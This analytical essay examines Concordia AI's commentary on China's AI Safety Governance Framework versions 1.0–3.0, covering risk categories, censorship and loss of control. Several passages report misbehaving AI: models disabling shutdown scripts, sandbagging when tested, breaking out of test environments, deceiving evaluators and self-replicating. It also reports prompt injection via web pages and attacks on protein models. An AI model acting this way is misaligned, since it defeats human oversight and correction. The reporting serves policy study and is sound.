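# Concordia AI's analyses of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 and 2.0

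## The framework, its authors and Concordia AI

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese policy document that classifies the risks of artificial intelligence and sets out technical and administrative countermeasures to them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, released the first version on 9 September 2024. The introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) gives the framework's aim as promoting "consensus and coordinated efforts" on AI safety among governments, companies, researchers and others. Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, as Jiang reported in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (2025). Framework 3.0 replaced it on 14 September 2026, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua.

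All three versions have the same structure, which Xinhua's notice summarizes as risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance. Inherent risks come from the AI's own models and algorithms, data or systems. Application risks arise when people use or misuse the AI. Readers outside China have mostly cared about a few entries called frontier risks. These are severe dangers from the most capable general-purpose AI, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

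Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, that official English versions accompanied both 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has the Chinese and English texts in one volume. But a translation leaves out what a Chinese official would already know, such as who backs the framework and whether it is binding. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, explains much of this background in English through a newsletter and a series of longer reports.

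### The bodies behind the text

Sheehan and Singer list TC260 among the organisations under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which they call the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, although TC260's full English name ends in "of SAC", for the Standardization Administration of China. The CAC guided the work on the framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to maintain its influence over AI policy, with TC260 supplying the technical strength.

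CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, is the other body under the CAC with a part in the framework. It normally deals with hacking and software flaws. For example, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in March 2026 CNCERT warned users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak their data.

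The drafting group has changed from version to version. The title page of Framework 1.0 carries TC260's name. Jiang credits Framework 2.0 to CNCERT, working with AI institutes, research bodies and companies. For Framework 3.0, Xinhua reports that TC260 assembled a group under CAC guidance that included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies. Xinhua doesn't mention CNCERT, but its list is open-ended. Framework 2.0 lists Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgements, so some of the companies that would have to follow any later rules had some involvement in its drafting.

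Sheehan and Singer also ask whom the framework is for, and conclude that its main audience is Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The official translations suggest a foreign audience, as does the stated purpose of Framework 1.0, which was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic programme. But the CAC launched Framework 2.0 at its annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, when it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. TC260 had also started turning Framework 1.0 into plans for domestic standards within four months. The release of Framework 3.0 fits their view. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) places it at the opening of the same annual event, this time in Jinan.

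### From binding rules to voluntary standards

In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI explained that Chinese AI policy has layers, ranging from hard measures to soft ones. Directives from the Communist Party leadership are at the top. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the country's domestic agenda, called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Ng took this as one of the strongest public signals so far that the leadership was worried about AI safety.

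State bodies respond to such directives with binding regulations. By the time of Ng's talk, China had three on AI, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services, and the CAC had led most of the work on them. Voluntary standards, on matters such as watermarks, rank below the regulations. Local governments add their own policies, and China has long tested policies locally before adopting them nationally. Ng counted six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence, and most of these policies were meant to promote the industry.

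China has been slow to pass a general AI law. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, but a senior legislative official later said he would rather apply existing rules flexibly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the broader strategy as adding AI provisions to existing laws. In October 2026, Concordia AI was still reporting on experts' drafts of such a law.

The framework belongs at the soft end of this range, arguably a step below the voluntary standards. Concordia AI's review of 2024 in *AI Safety in China* discusses it alongside standards but notes that it is "not a formal standard". *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, likewise treats it as non-binding guidance. This status is easy to miss because AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, labels its entry for Framework 1.0, *AI Safety Governance Framework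 v1.0 (TC260)*, as "enacted", a term better suited to a statute.

Developers must obey the Interim Generative AI Services Management Measures of July 2023. Anyone who offers the Chinese public a chatbot or an image generator must register it with the government. The developer carries out a safety and security assessment, which includes testing the model against a bank of questions. Regulators get access to the model before launch to verify its performance themselves, and the provincial and national cyberspace authorities must both approve it. Concordia AI writes that the process resembles a licensing regime. By its count, developers had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The framework gives the CAC no comparable power to keep a product off the market.

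Regulators test mostly for content security, which means keeping illegal or politically forbidden material out of AI output. The question bank covers risks that TC260 set out in a technical document of February 2024, including content that violates "core socialist values", discriminatory content and commercial violations. That document was not a law either, but it gained force because the assessments that the 2023 measures require largely follow it. The framework could come to matter in the same way. For example, Ng says that if regulators became worried that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, they could plausibly tell developers to add a test for that risk to the assessment they already file.

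The one precedent Ng describes is not encouraging. In the same February document, TC260 told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and misuse for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, but attached no concrete tests to them. When the committee began converting the document into a national standard, which would carry more authority, its first draft in May 2024 did not specify these risks at all. The framework, published four months later, has extensive passages on frontier risks. Ng saw it as some indication of how standards bodies were thinking, but left open whether any of those passages would reach the final standards.

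### One word for safety and security

The Chinese title of the framework contains the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". The cover of Framework 3.0 uses both translations, with "Safety" in the title and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Haynes Boone's lawyers translate the title as "AI Security Governance Framework". Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses "Safety/Security" in the title of *ChinAI #343*. Concordia AI notes that the official English text of the Third Plenum decision has "safety" where some earlier documents had "security". The change may reflect a new emphasis among China's leaders, or only a translator's sense of what foreign readers now expect.

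The double meaning affects what goes into the document. English-speaking researchers who talk about AI safety usually mean accidents, misuse and loss of control. In Framework 3.0's chapter on inherent risks, TC260 includes models that deceive their evaluators or hide what they can do, as well as models that attackers trick into producing illegal information. A few pages later, it covers the danger that other countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. All of these are problems of *anquan*, and a Chinese official would not find it odd to group them together.

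China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) takes a much harsher view of this. It grants that dialogue on catastrophic risks is worth having, but argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". One can accept that and still take the passages on weapons and loss of control at face value. But a Chinese pledge to strengthen AI *anquan* is not necessarily a pledge about frontier risks, since it may be about censorship or data leaks.

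### Concordia AI and its stake

Concordia AI is interested in frontier risks, so it emphasizes different points than someone concerned mainly with censorship would. The key takeaway in its *AI Safety in China #17*, which covered Framework 1.0, is that a standards body had released China's first such framework "with substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

Concordia AI's founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, has advised some leading AI firms and is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, according to a speaker's profile, Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*. Ng's work at Concordia AI has included its dealings with the United Nations, the global AI safety summits and Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts from different countries), according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Concordia AI also hosts a safety forum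 at the World AI Conference, a large annual industry gathering in Shanghai.

Concordia AI's main publication for foreign readers is the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, which had reached issue 31 by the end of October 2026. The issue on Framework 3.0 came out nine days after the framework. Concordia AI also publishes longer reports titled *State of AI Safety in China*, the first of which appeared in October 2023. The 2024 edition, a deck of 107 slides, followed on 14 May 2024. An edition for 2025 came next, and the latest was published on 14 July 2026. The reports cover technical research, expert opinion and the conduct of companies as well as government documents. Concordia AI also keeps databases of Chinese policy documents and safety papers, and since July 2026 it has run the second version of a platform that tests AI models for frontier risks.

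Concordia AI takes part in the field it reports on. In July 2025 it and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research laboratory, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. This is separate from TC260's similarly named framework and narrower, setting out a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of the most capable systems. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the two organisations also published an analysis of the frontier risks that various Chinese and foreign models pose. The more seriously Chinese regulators take these risks, the more use they are likely to have for such work.

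Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Concordia AI's partner Shanghai AI Lab, also praised Framework 2.0 as a "major leap" in governance logic in a commentary on the CAC's website, which China Daily (2025) quotes. The framework is also convenient evidence for a position Concordia AI has taken publicly. Its chief executive argued in Time, under the headline *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, that Americans are wrong to think China is indifferent to AI safety.

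None of this is a reason to distrust Concordia AI's factual claims. It called the framework "not a formal standard" and described the registration tests as aimed at domestic concerns, though neither point helps the case in Time. In May 2026 it reported from its own monitoring that safety against loss of control was stagnating. Its emphasis does call for some care. AI Frontiers' commentators praise its joint work with Shanghai AI Lab, but still judge China's safety efforts far less mature than America's and think Chinese policy puts AI development and economic growth ahead of frontier safety.

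It is less clear whether Concordia AI had any part in TC260's framework. Sheehan and Singer say the acknowledgements of Framework 2.0 list government-adjacent technical organisations, laboratories, universities and companies. They name only Alibaba and Huawei from that list, so Concordia AI could also be on it.

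## Concordia AI on version 1.0: frontier risks named, few measures to match

In Concordia AI's view, TC260 gave frontier risks real attention in Framework 1.0 but proposed little that would address them. This is fairly easy to check, because TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists 26 risks and 21 technical measures and ends with a table matching the measures to the risks.

### The 26 risks

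Half of the entries are inherent risks and half are application risks. TC260 divides them into seven categories:

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models and algorithms | 6 | Attackers craft inputs that trick a model into wrong answers |
| Inherent: data | 4 | Developers collect training data without consent |
| Inherent: AI systems | 3 | Software tools for building AI contain flaws or planted backdoors |
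| Application: cyberspace | 5 | Officials or employees type confidential information into a chatbot |
| Application: real-world | 3 | Criminals use AI to learn techniques or conceal what they did |
| Application: cognitive | 2 | Personalised services trap people in "information cocoons" |
| Application: ethical | 3 | AI unsettles traditional views on employment, fertility and education |

Three of the 26 entries are about frontier risks, each in a different category. One, listed under cyberspace risks, covers cyberattacks. TC260 expects attackers to use AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords, and write malicious code and phishing emails, all of which "lower the threshold for cyberattacks".

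The framework lists weapons among its real-world risks, under "dual-use" items and technologies, those with both civilian and military uses. TC260 warns of AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" who want to design, make, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles. The same entry covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities across many targets.

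Loss of control is the last entry on the list, and TC260 classes it as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and changes to the social order. The entry describes AI that might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". The entry's title places this "in the future". An earlier entry, on AI in areas such as finance, energy and self-driving cars, also uses the phrase "loss of control", but to mean a system failing because of misuse or an outside attack.

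### Concordia AI's reading

Concordia AI published its first account of the framework in its newsletter that autumn. It praised the framework's "substantial treatment" of frontier risks but wrote that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". It also gave TC260 credit for three broader proposals: more research on explainability (working out why an AI system produces a given output), tracking and sharing information about safety incidents, and international cooperation on standards.

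Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025), published a few months later, again mentions the frontier risks and the three broader proposals but omits the criticism that the technical measures were weak. It cites the framework as one of two examples of Chinese standards organisations "expanding focus on frontier safety risks". Space may explain the omission, since the review covers a whole year of policy, research and company news. But someone who read only the review would get a more favourable impression of Framework 1.0 than Concordia AI gave in its newsletter.

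### What TC260 proposed against each frontier risk

For weapons, including biological ones, the closing table points to two measures. Developers and providers should restrict a service to what its users need and remove features that people might abuse. They should also improve their ability to trace the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. In the section on data, TC260 also tells developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training data. This instruction is easy to miss because the table links it to harmful training data and data leaks rather than to weapons.

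The word "largely" in Concordia AI's criticism is therefore a needed qualification, since two of these three instructions name biological weapons and together they cover both the training of a model and its use. But the instructions are very general. TC260 recommends regular safety testing but doesn't ask anyone to test whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, or say what result should lead a developer to hold a model back. It is also hard to see how anyone could trace end use once people have downloaded a model and are running it on their own computers.

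The measure for cyberattacks doesn't fit the risk well. TC260 calls for a mechanism to stop outsiders from interfering with a running model, but the risk it lists is attackers using a model that works properly. The service limits TC260 recommends to counter weapons risks would also apply to cyber weapons, though its end-use measure mentions only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

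TC260 proposes only one measure against loss of control, which is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments, critical infrastructure and public health, should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". This would help if the AI managing a power grid began to behave strangely. It would help much less against the danger TC260 describes, because an AI that copies itself and gathers resources could start doing so in a developer's laboratory or on a rented server, neither of which is obviously in a key sector. TC260 never suggests testing models for these abilities before release.

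The guidelines at the end of the document add a little more. Organisations in key sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Developers should come up with "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep "value and ethical risks" controllable. Read generously, this could cover loss of control, which TC260 counts as an ethical risk. I doubt the drafters meant it to, because the sentence begins with bias in models and is otherwise about the quality of training data.

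Concordia AI's criticism is fair on cyberattacks and loss of control, and slightly harsh on weapons. But weak measures are common throughout Framework 1.0. Five of the six risks from models and algorithms, from discrimination to the theft of a model, share one instruction about secure development standards. For "information and content safety", TC260 lists only the protection against tampering that it also lists for cyberattacks. Chinese regulators clearly care a great deal about content, so a thin measure in the framework is poor evidence that they don't care about a risk. For content, though, TC260 had already written detailed tests in another document.

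### The February 2024 document

That document is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the basis of the registration tests. It came out on 29 February 2024, a little over six months before Framework 1.0, and is far more exact than the framework.

An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the image of the state. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

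A developer has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. Human reviewers then check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all the listed risks. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question.

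None of the 31 risks is a frontier risk. The warning about long-term risks such as deception and self-replication is a single sentence at the end of chapter 4. TC260 requires the safety assessment to cover chapters 5 through 8, so a developer could ignore the warning and still report that it had fully met the requirements.

Concordia AI's 2024 review mentions the warning only in a footnote. Ng had left open whether frontier risks, absent from the first draft of the national standard, would appear in the final text. The government issued the standard on 25 April 2025, seven months after the framework, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the final text did not restore the warning about them. The standard took effect that November. It is officially "recommended", but Concordia AI describes it as a requirement in practice, because developers must submit their keyword lists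 and test data when they register.

### Is it mostly censorship?

The main objection to Concordia AI's emphasis is that in official Chinese usage, "AI safety" largely means control of political content. The China Media Project makes this case against Western observers who see Chinese and foreign views of AI safety converging, and names Sheehan as one. Its main evidence is the 2025 standard, which still lists violations of core socialist values first. One of the bodies that drafted the standard also helped write sample test questions in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity".

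The China Media Project also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek recommended none and offered only assurances about the government's work for all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also praised government initiatives.

The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) found much the same a year later. In its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), the group describes asking Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to evaluate Xi Jinping and to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989. The model suggested changing the subject, but gave a detailed answer when asked to evaluate Donald Trump.

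Chinese regulation may not explain every refusal of this kind. HRIC cites a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, which tested ten leading models, some from outside China. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, against 14% for more permissive ones. HRIC suggests that such refusals can result from the models' training data. Even so, the Chinese standard sets explicit political tests, which very likely have some effect on the models.

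This is good evidence about the registration rules but weaker evidence about Framework 1.0, which has a different list of risks. Three of the framework's 26 entries are directly about controlling harmful or politically sensitive material: harmful content in training data, information and content safety, and "cognitive warfare", which includes fake news and interference in other countries' affairs. The content safety entry mentions threats to "ideological security", so the framework certainly includes political concerns. A looser count would add discriminatory outputs, false statements by AI, unlabelled synthetic media and information cocoons, for a total of seven.

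Content therefore accounts for 12% to 27% of the list, depending on how strictly one counts, and frontier risks for 12%, so it would be wrong to call the list either a censorship document or a frontier safety document. The other 16 entries are mostly about matters such as stolen data, unreliable software, insecure supply chains and ordinary crime, which is roughly what one would expect from a cybersecurity committee.

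Counting entries is limited because it gives every risk the same weight. A developer registering a chatbot in late 2024 had to prepare at least 2,000 questions on the 31 listed risks, but TC260 required none on biological weapons or self-replication. The China Media Project's account of what Chinese regulators make companies test is much more accurate than a reader of Framework 1.0 alone would guess.

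### How far the emphasis could mislead

Concordia AI's wording overstates how large a part frontier risks play in Framework 1.0. Its newsletter calls their treatment "substantial", and Ng said in her talk that the framework mentions them "extensively". The three entries total four sentences in the English text, which is a real advance on the one sentence in the February document but still not very much.

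The newsletter's summary of the framework also leaves out the entry on content safety. Concordia AI names all seven categories of risk but gives examples only from the frontier entries, which it considers the most relevant to frontier AI safety. Its regular readers presumably subscribe for that topic, but someone new to the subject could finish the summary without learning that TC260 was concerned with ideological security.

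Readers of Concordia AI's other work are much less likely to be misled. Its 2024 review openly states that the registration tests have a domestic focus, and its report on the 2025 standard says bluntly that frontier risks are missing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* even reports evidence that loss of control is not a pressing concern in Beijing. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control unlikely in the near term.

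## Concordia AI on version 2.0: catastrophic risk and loss of control

Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0, so the list hardly grew from the 26 in Framework 1.0. TC260 made bigger changes to how it sorted the risks and how much it wrote about some of them. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), TC260 attributes the update in the preface to two advances "beyond expectation": reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and small, capable open-source models, which made it much easier to set up an AI system.

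### What TC260 added

In version 2.0, TC260 added a third category, derivative risks, to inherent and application risks. Derivative risks are AI's effects on society at large, such as falling demand for labour, the electricity, land and water that computing centres consume, and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. Geopolitechs mistakenly lists them as a category of version 1.0 too, which had only the other two.

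Loss of control belongs to the new category. TC260 lists almost the same dangers as in Framework 1.0 and still describes them as future risks. It adds only that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence.

The substantive additions on loss of control are elsewhere in the document. TC260 adopted a new governing principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explains in a commentary that the principle should guard against runaway risks to human survival and development. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and calls for a control system at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority".

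TC260 also uses the phrase "loss of control" in its entry on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, but there it means losing control of knowledge, and the AI may be working as designed. In Framework 1.0, TC260 had warned that AI could make such weapons easier for non-experts to build, and it now explains how. Developers train models on very broad data, which may include the basic science behind these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents to help answer questions. Terrorists could exploit either. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI training takes in knowledge with military uses.

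They also credit Framework 2.0 with the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. TC260 warns that a flaw in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". The subject was delicate because the Chinese government has generally supported open-source AI. Concordia AI summarizes a *Science* article by Chinese legal and industry experts, who note that China's rules exempt the open-sourcing of models. The experts suggest "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced ones.

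### Five levels of risk

Framework 1.0 only mentioned the idea of grading AI systems. In Framework 2.0, TC260 set out five levels of risk. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, translates these as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A system's grade depends on its application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use.

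The table below applies these factors to two invented cases. The grades are only an illustration and don't come from TC260.

| | A shop's customer-service chatbot | A widely used open-weight model with advanced biology skills |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Questions about orders and refunds | Anything from homework to laboratory work |
| Level of intelligence | Modest | High, with expert knowledge of biology |
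| Scale | Many customers, but one company can switch it off | Many users, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Plausible grade | Low or moderate | Major or extremely serious |

The chatbot is easy to grade. It would move up a level or two if the shop let it issue payments or access medical records, which seems right.

The open-weight model is much harder to grade because it has no single application scenario. A grader might call the risk considerable based on what most people do with the model, but would choose the top level based on the worst thing a user could do with it. Scale is also a poor guide. One capable terrorist could cause a disaster, so a model with a thousand downloads could be nearly as dangerous as one with a million.

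Sheehan and Singer call the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and note that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard. The title SESEC gives for the standard refers to grading AI applications, an approach that suits the chatbot better than a general-purpose model whose uses are unknown at release.

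### Whether the measures caught up with the risks

Concordia AI had complained that Framework 1.0 offered few technical measures for frontier risks. Geopolitechs sees a large improvement in the second version, comparing 1.0 to a "declaration" and 2.0 to an "instruction manual". It counts more than 30 measures across the life of an AI system. For example, developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version, and companies deploying AI should check outside tools for vulnerabilities. These measures are useful for ordinary engineering, but Framework 2.0 gives much less guidance on weapons, open models and loss of control.

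TC260 calls for developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, as it already did in Framework 1.0. This is a sensible measure, particularly for open-weight models, because users can stop a downloaded model from refusing dangerous requests but can't so easily get knowledge from it that it never learned.

Yet the measure doesn't fully block either route that TC260 describes. Much of the basic science is in ordinary textbooks, and a filter strict enough to remove it would leave a model bad at chemistry and biology. Retrieval is a bigger problem, because a system that looks up documents can find material that its developer kept out of training. Developers would also have to control what the system can look up, and test the finished product with its tools attached.

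Concordia AI also reports on SafeProtein, a study in which researchers from Peking University, Stanford and elsewhere attacked specialised biology models built to work with proteins. Up to 70% of the attacks succeeded in getting the models to regenerate harmful protein sequences or structures. A filter designed to catch documents about weapons might not prevent this in a model trained on protein data.

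TC260 says only that the assessment of how flaws spread from open-weight models "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer find this "unsatisfying". That seems fair, because the sentence doesn't specify who should do the assessment or what result should stop a release.

Chinese researchers were working on more specific defences at the time. Concordia AI describes a method from Peking University and Tsinghua University for erasing hazardous knowledge from a model. Another, from South China University of Technology, makes a model lose its general ability to follow instructions if someone retrains it for harmful purposes. Both teams report that their methods work better than earlier ones, though it is probably unrealistic to expect a national framework to require techniques this new.

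TC260 made more progress on loss of control. Its only measure in Framework 1.0 was emergency management for AI in key sectors. In Framework 2.0, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, which at least addresses the danger directly.

But a switch is only useful while the operator controls the system it is connected to. If an AI has copied itself to another server, as TC260 fears could happen, stopping the original doesn't stop the copy. Someone has to notice the AI's tendency to copy itself before it does so, preferably before release.

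TC260 described self-replication as a future possibility, but the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab was already testing models for it. In a paper that Concordia AI summarizes, the lab's researchers put 21 models into situations where copying themselves might look useful, such as a surge in workload or a cut in computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". These were staged tests, and the tendency is still some way short of an actual escape.

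### How large a change was it?

Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab called Framework 2.0 a "major leap" because, in his view, the core aim has changed from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control. He also argues that the derivative risks go beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation" to include social structures, science and humanity's long-term survival.

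He is right that loss of control moved from the last entry in a list to a governing principle, but "major leap" still seems too strong. In Framework 1.0, TC260 had already warned about AI seizing control from humans and asked organisations in key sectors to keep AI under human authorisation. The commentary also appeared on the CAC's own website, where one would not expect harsh criticism.

Sheehan and Singer are more reserved. They think Framework 2.0 shows an attempt to consider large-scale risks early, and they quote Hong's view that the framework brought existential risks into policy considerations. But they ask how the Communist Party ranks the nearly thirty risks, which the framework doesn't settle. Control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. They add that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk, in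 both rhetoric and practice.

Some later observers are more sceptical. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in July 2026, finds that Chinese authorities still concentrate on information security and content. It predicts that proposals about loss of control will get little support from them. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, was less sceptical, describing Framework 2.0 as one of several documents that raised AI safety as an issue for the Chinese government to consider. The speaker said the government hadn't yet "made up their mind on what they think of it".

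ChinaTalk's description fits Framework 2.0 best. The Chinese government would probably have asked for more than stronger assessment if it had firmly concluded that open-weight models could help terrorists, and it would have had little reason to raise the subject if it didn't care.

### Concordia AI on the documents around 2.0

Issues 23 and 24 of Concordia AI's newsletter, from late 2025, cover documents released around the time of Framework 2.0 rather than the framework's own text. These documents are a good test of how far the new language had spread, and Concordia AI is fairly unenthusiastic about them.

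On 22 September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0, TC260 released guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. They cover incidents involving content, data and cyberattacks, and sort them into four levels of severity. The top level includes, for example, AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security.

Concordia AI found that the guidelines briefly mention AI-driven cyberattacks but do not cover other dangerous misuse or loss of control. A company whose model began copying itself to outside servers would therefore have had no obvious category for reporting it. Concordia AI still saw some value in the guidelines, because response teams, drills and reporting channels could later be used for frontier risks too.

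In November, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control. Concordia AI thought it was the first policy document released directly by the central government to highlight the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention dangers from AI. TC260's list of weapons was therefore broader than the central government's, though Concordia AI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. The government may just have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted.

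The same month, experts at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report that discussed weapons and loss of control at length. It proposed emergency measures such as halting the deployment of a dangerous model. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. Concordia AI concluded that experts were driving the discussion of frontier risks there and that top political leaders were not yet doing so.

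### Why CAICT ranked loss of control lower

On 24 November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety. It proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved.

CAICT rated loss of control from artificial general intelligence a medium-to-low priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries a medium priority because they are likely, though less damaging. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

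CAICT's ranking undercuts the idea that Chinese institutions had come to see loss of control as urgent, though it doesn't strictly contradict Framework 2.0. Likelihood isn't one of TC260's three grading factors, so a risk could be "extremely serious" on its scale and still be a low priority. CAICT also answers to a different ministry from the CAC.

CAICT's report doesn't discuss nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance. Its work on cyberattacks was far more concrete. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Chinese companies and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. In one set of tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

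Concordia AI reports that Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a group inside TC260 whose vice-chairs include Wei Kai of CAICT. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

### What Framework 3.0 kept and changed

CAICT's low ranking of loss of control depended on the risk being distant, which became harder to maintain within a year. In Framework 3.0, TC260 still lists escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it adds an entry on misbehaving models to the inherent risks. There, TC260 warns that a model may deceive its evaluators, break rules to finish a task, give itself system privileges or refuse instructions.

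A box beside the entry gives cases from industry reports. After a user told them to shut down, some models kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others performed worse on purpose once they detected a test. Some broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The first case is a direct problem for Framework 2.0's one-click control, since a model that can rewrite the script behind the button may be able to keep running after someone presses it.

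In the preface, TC260 also writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve themselves and so speed up further progress. It calls for vigilance about whether the pace and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control. The danger is similar to the sudden "leaps" described in Framework 2.0, but TC260 now describes a trend that has begun.

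Agents get the most new space. TC260 retained the principle on preventing loss of control but now opens it with agents whose behaviour gets out of hand. It lists four kinds of risk specific to them:

- An agent may misuse an identity or permissions.
- It may misread its task or plan badly.
- Attackers may hijack or poison the tools it calls.
- Its memory may be false, polluted or stolen.

A separate entry covers agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate goal. The appendix on managing agent risks is nine pages long in the Chinese text, three times the length of the appendix on grading.

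TC260 is more precise about open-weight models as well. It notes that users can remove or weaken the models' safeguards and that developers can't patch every copy. In the same entry, it also criticizes closed models because outsiders can hardly audit safeguards that one company designs in private. Both criticisms are fair, though making them together may also suit a government that supports open-source AI.

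Other parts have changed less. Risk grading still depends on the same three factors. TC260 calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks, but in the same sentence gives first priority to innovation and development.

Political attention to loss of control had also grown by the time Framework 3.0 came out. DigiChina's *Forum* identifies a speech by Xi Jinping at the World AI Conference in July 2026 as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. It cautions that neither the speech nor other signals make clear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI. Concordia AI headlined its issue of 10 September, four days before the release, "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". It then covered the framework under the headline "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump".

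## What the framework commits Chinese authorities to, and what they have delivered

No version of the framework legally binds ministries, regulators or companies, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. In a state television interview on Framework 3.0 (text in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), the presenter described the document as guidance rather than mandatory law and asked how it could lead companies to act. Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, replied that regulators can measure companies against it when supervising them. Wen also expected companies that follow it voluntarily to earn more trust from customers.

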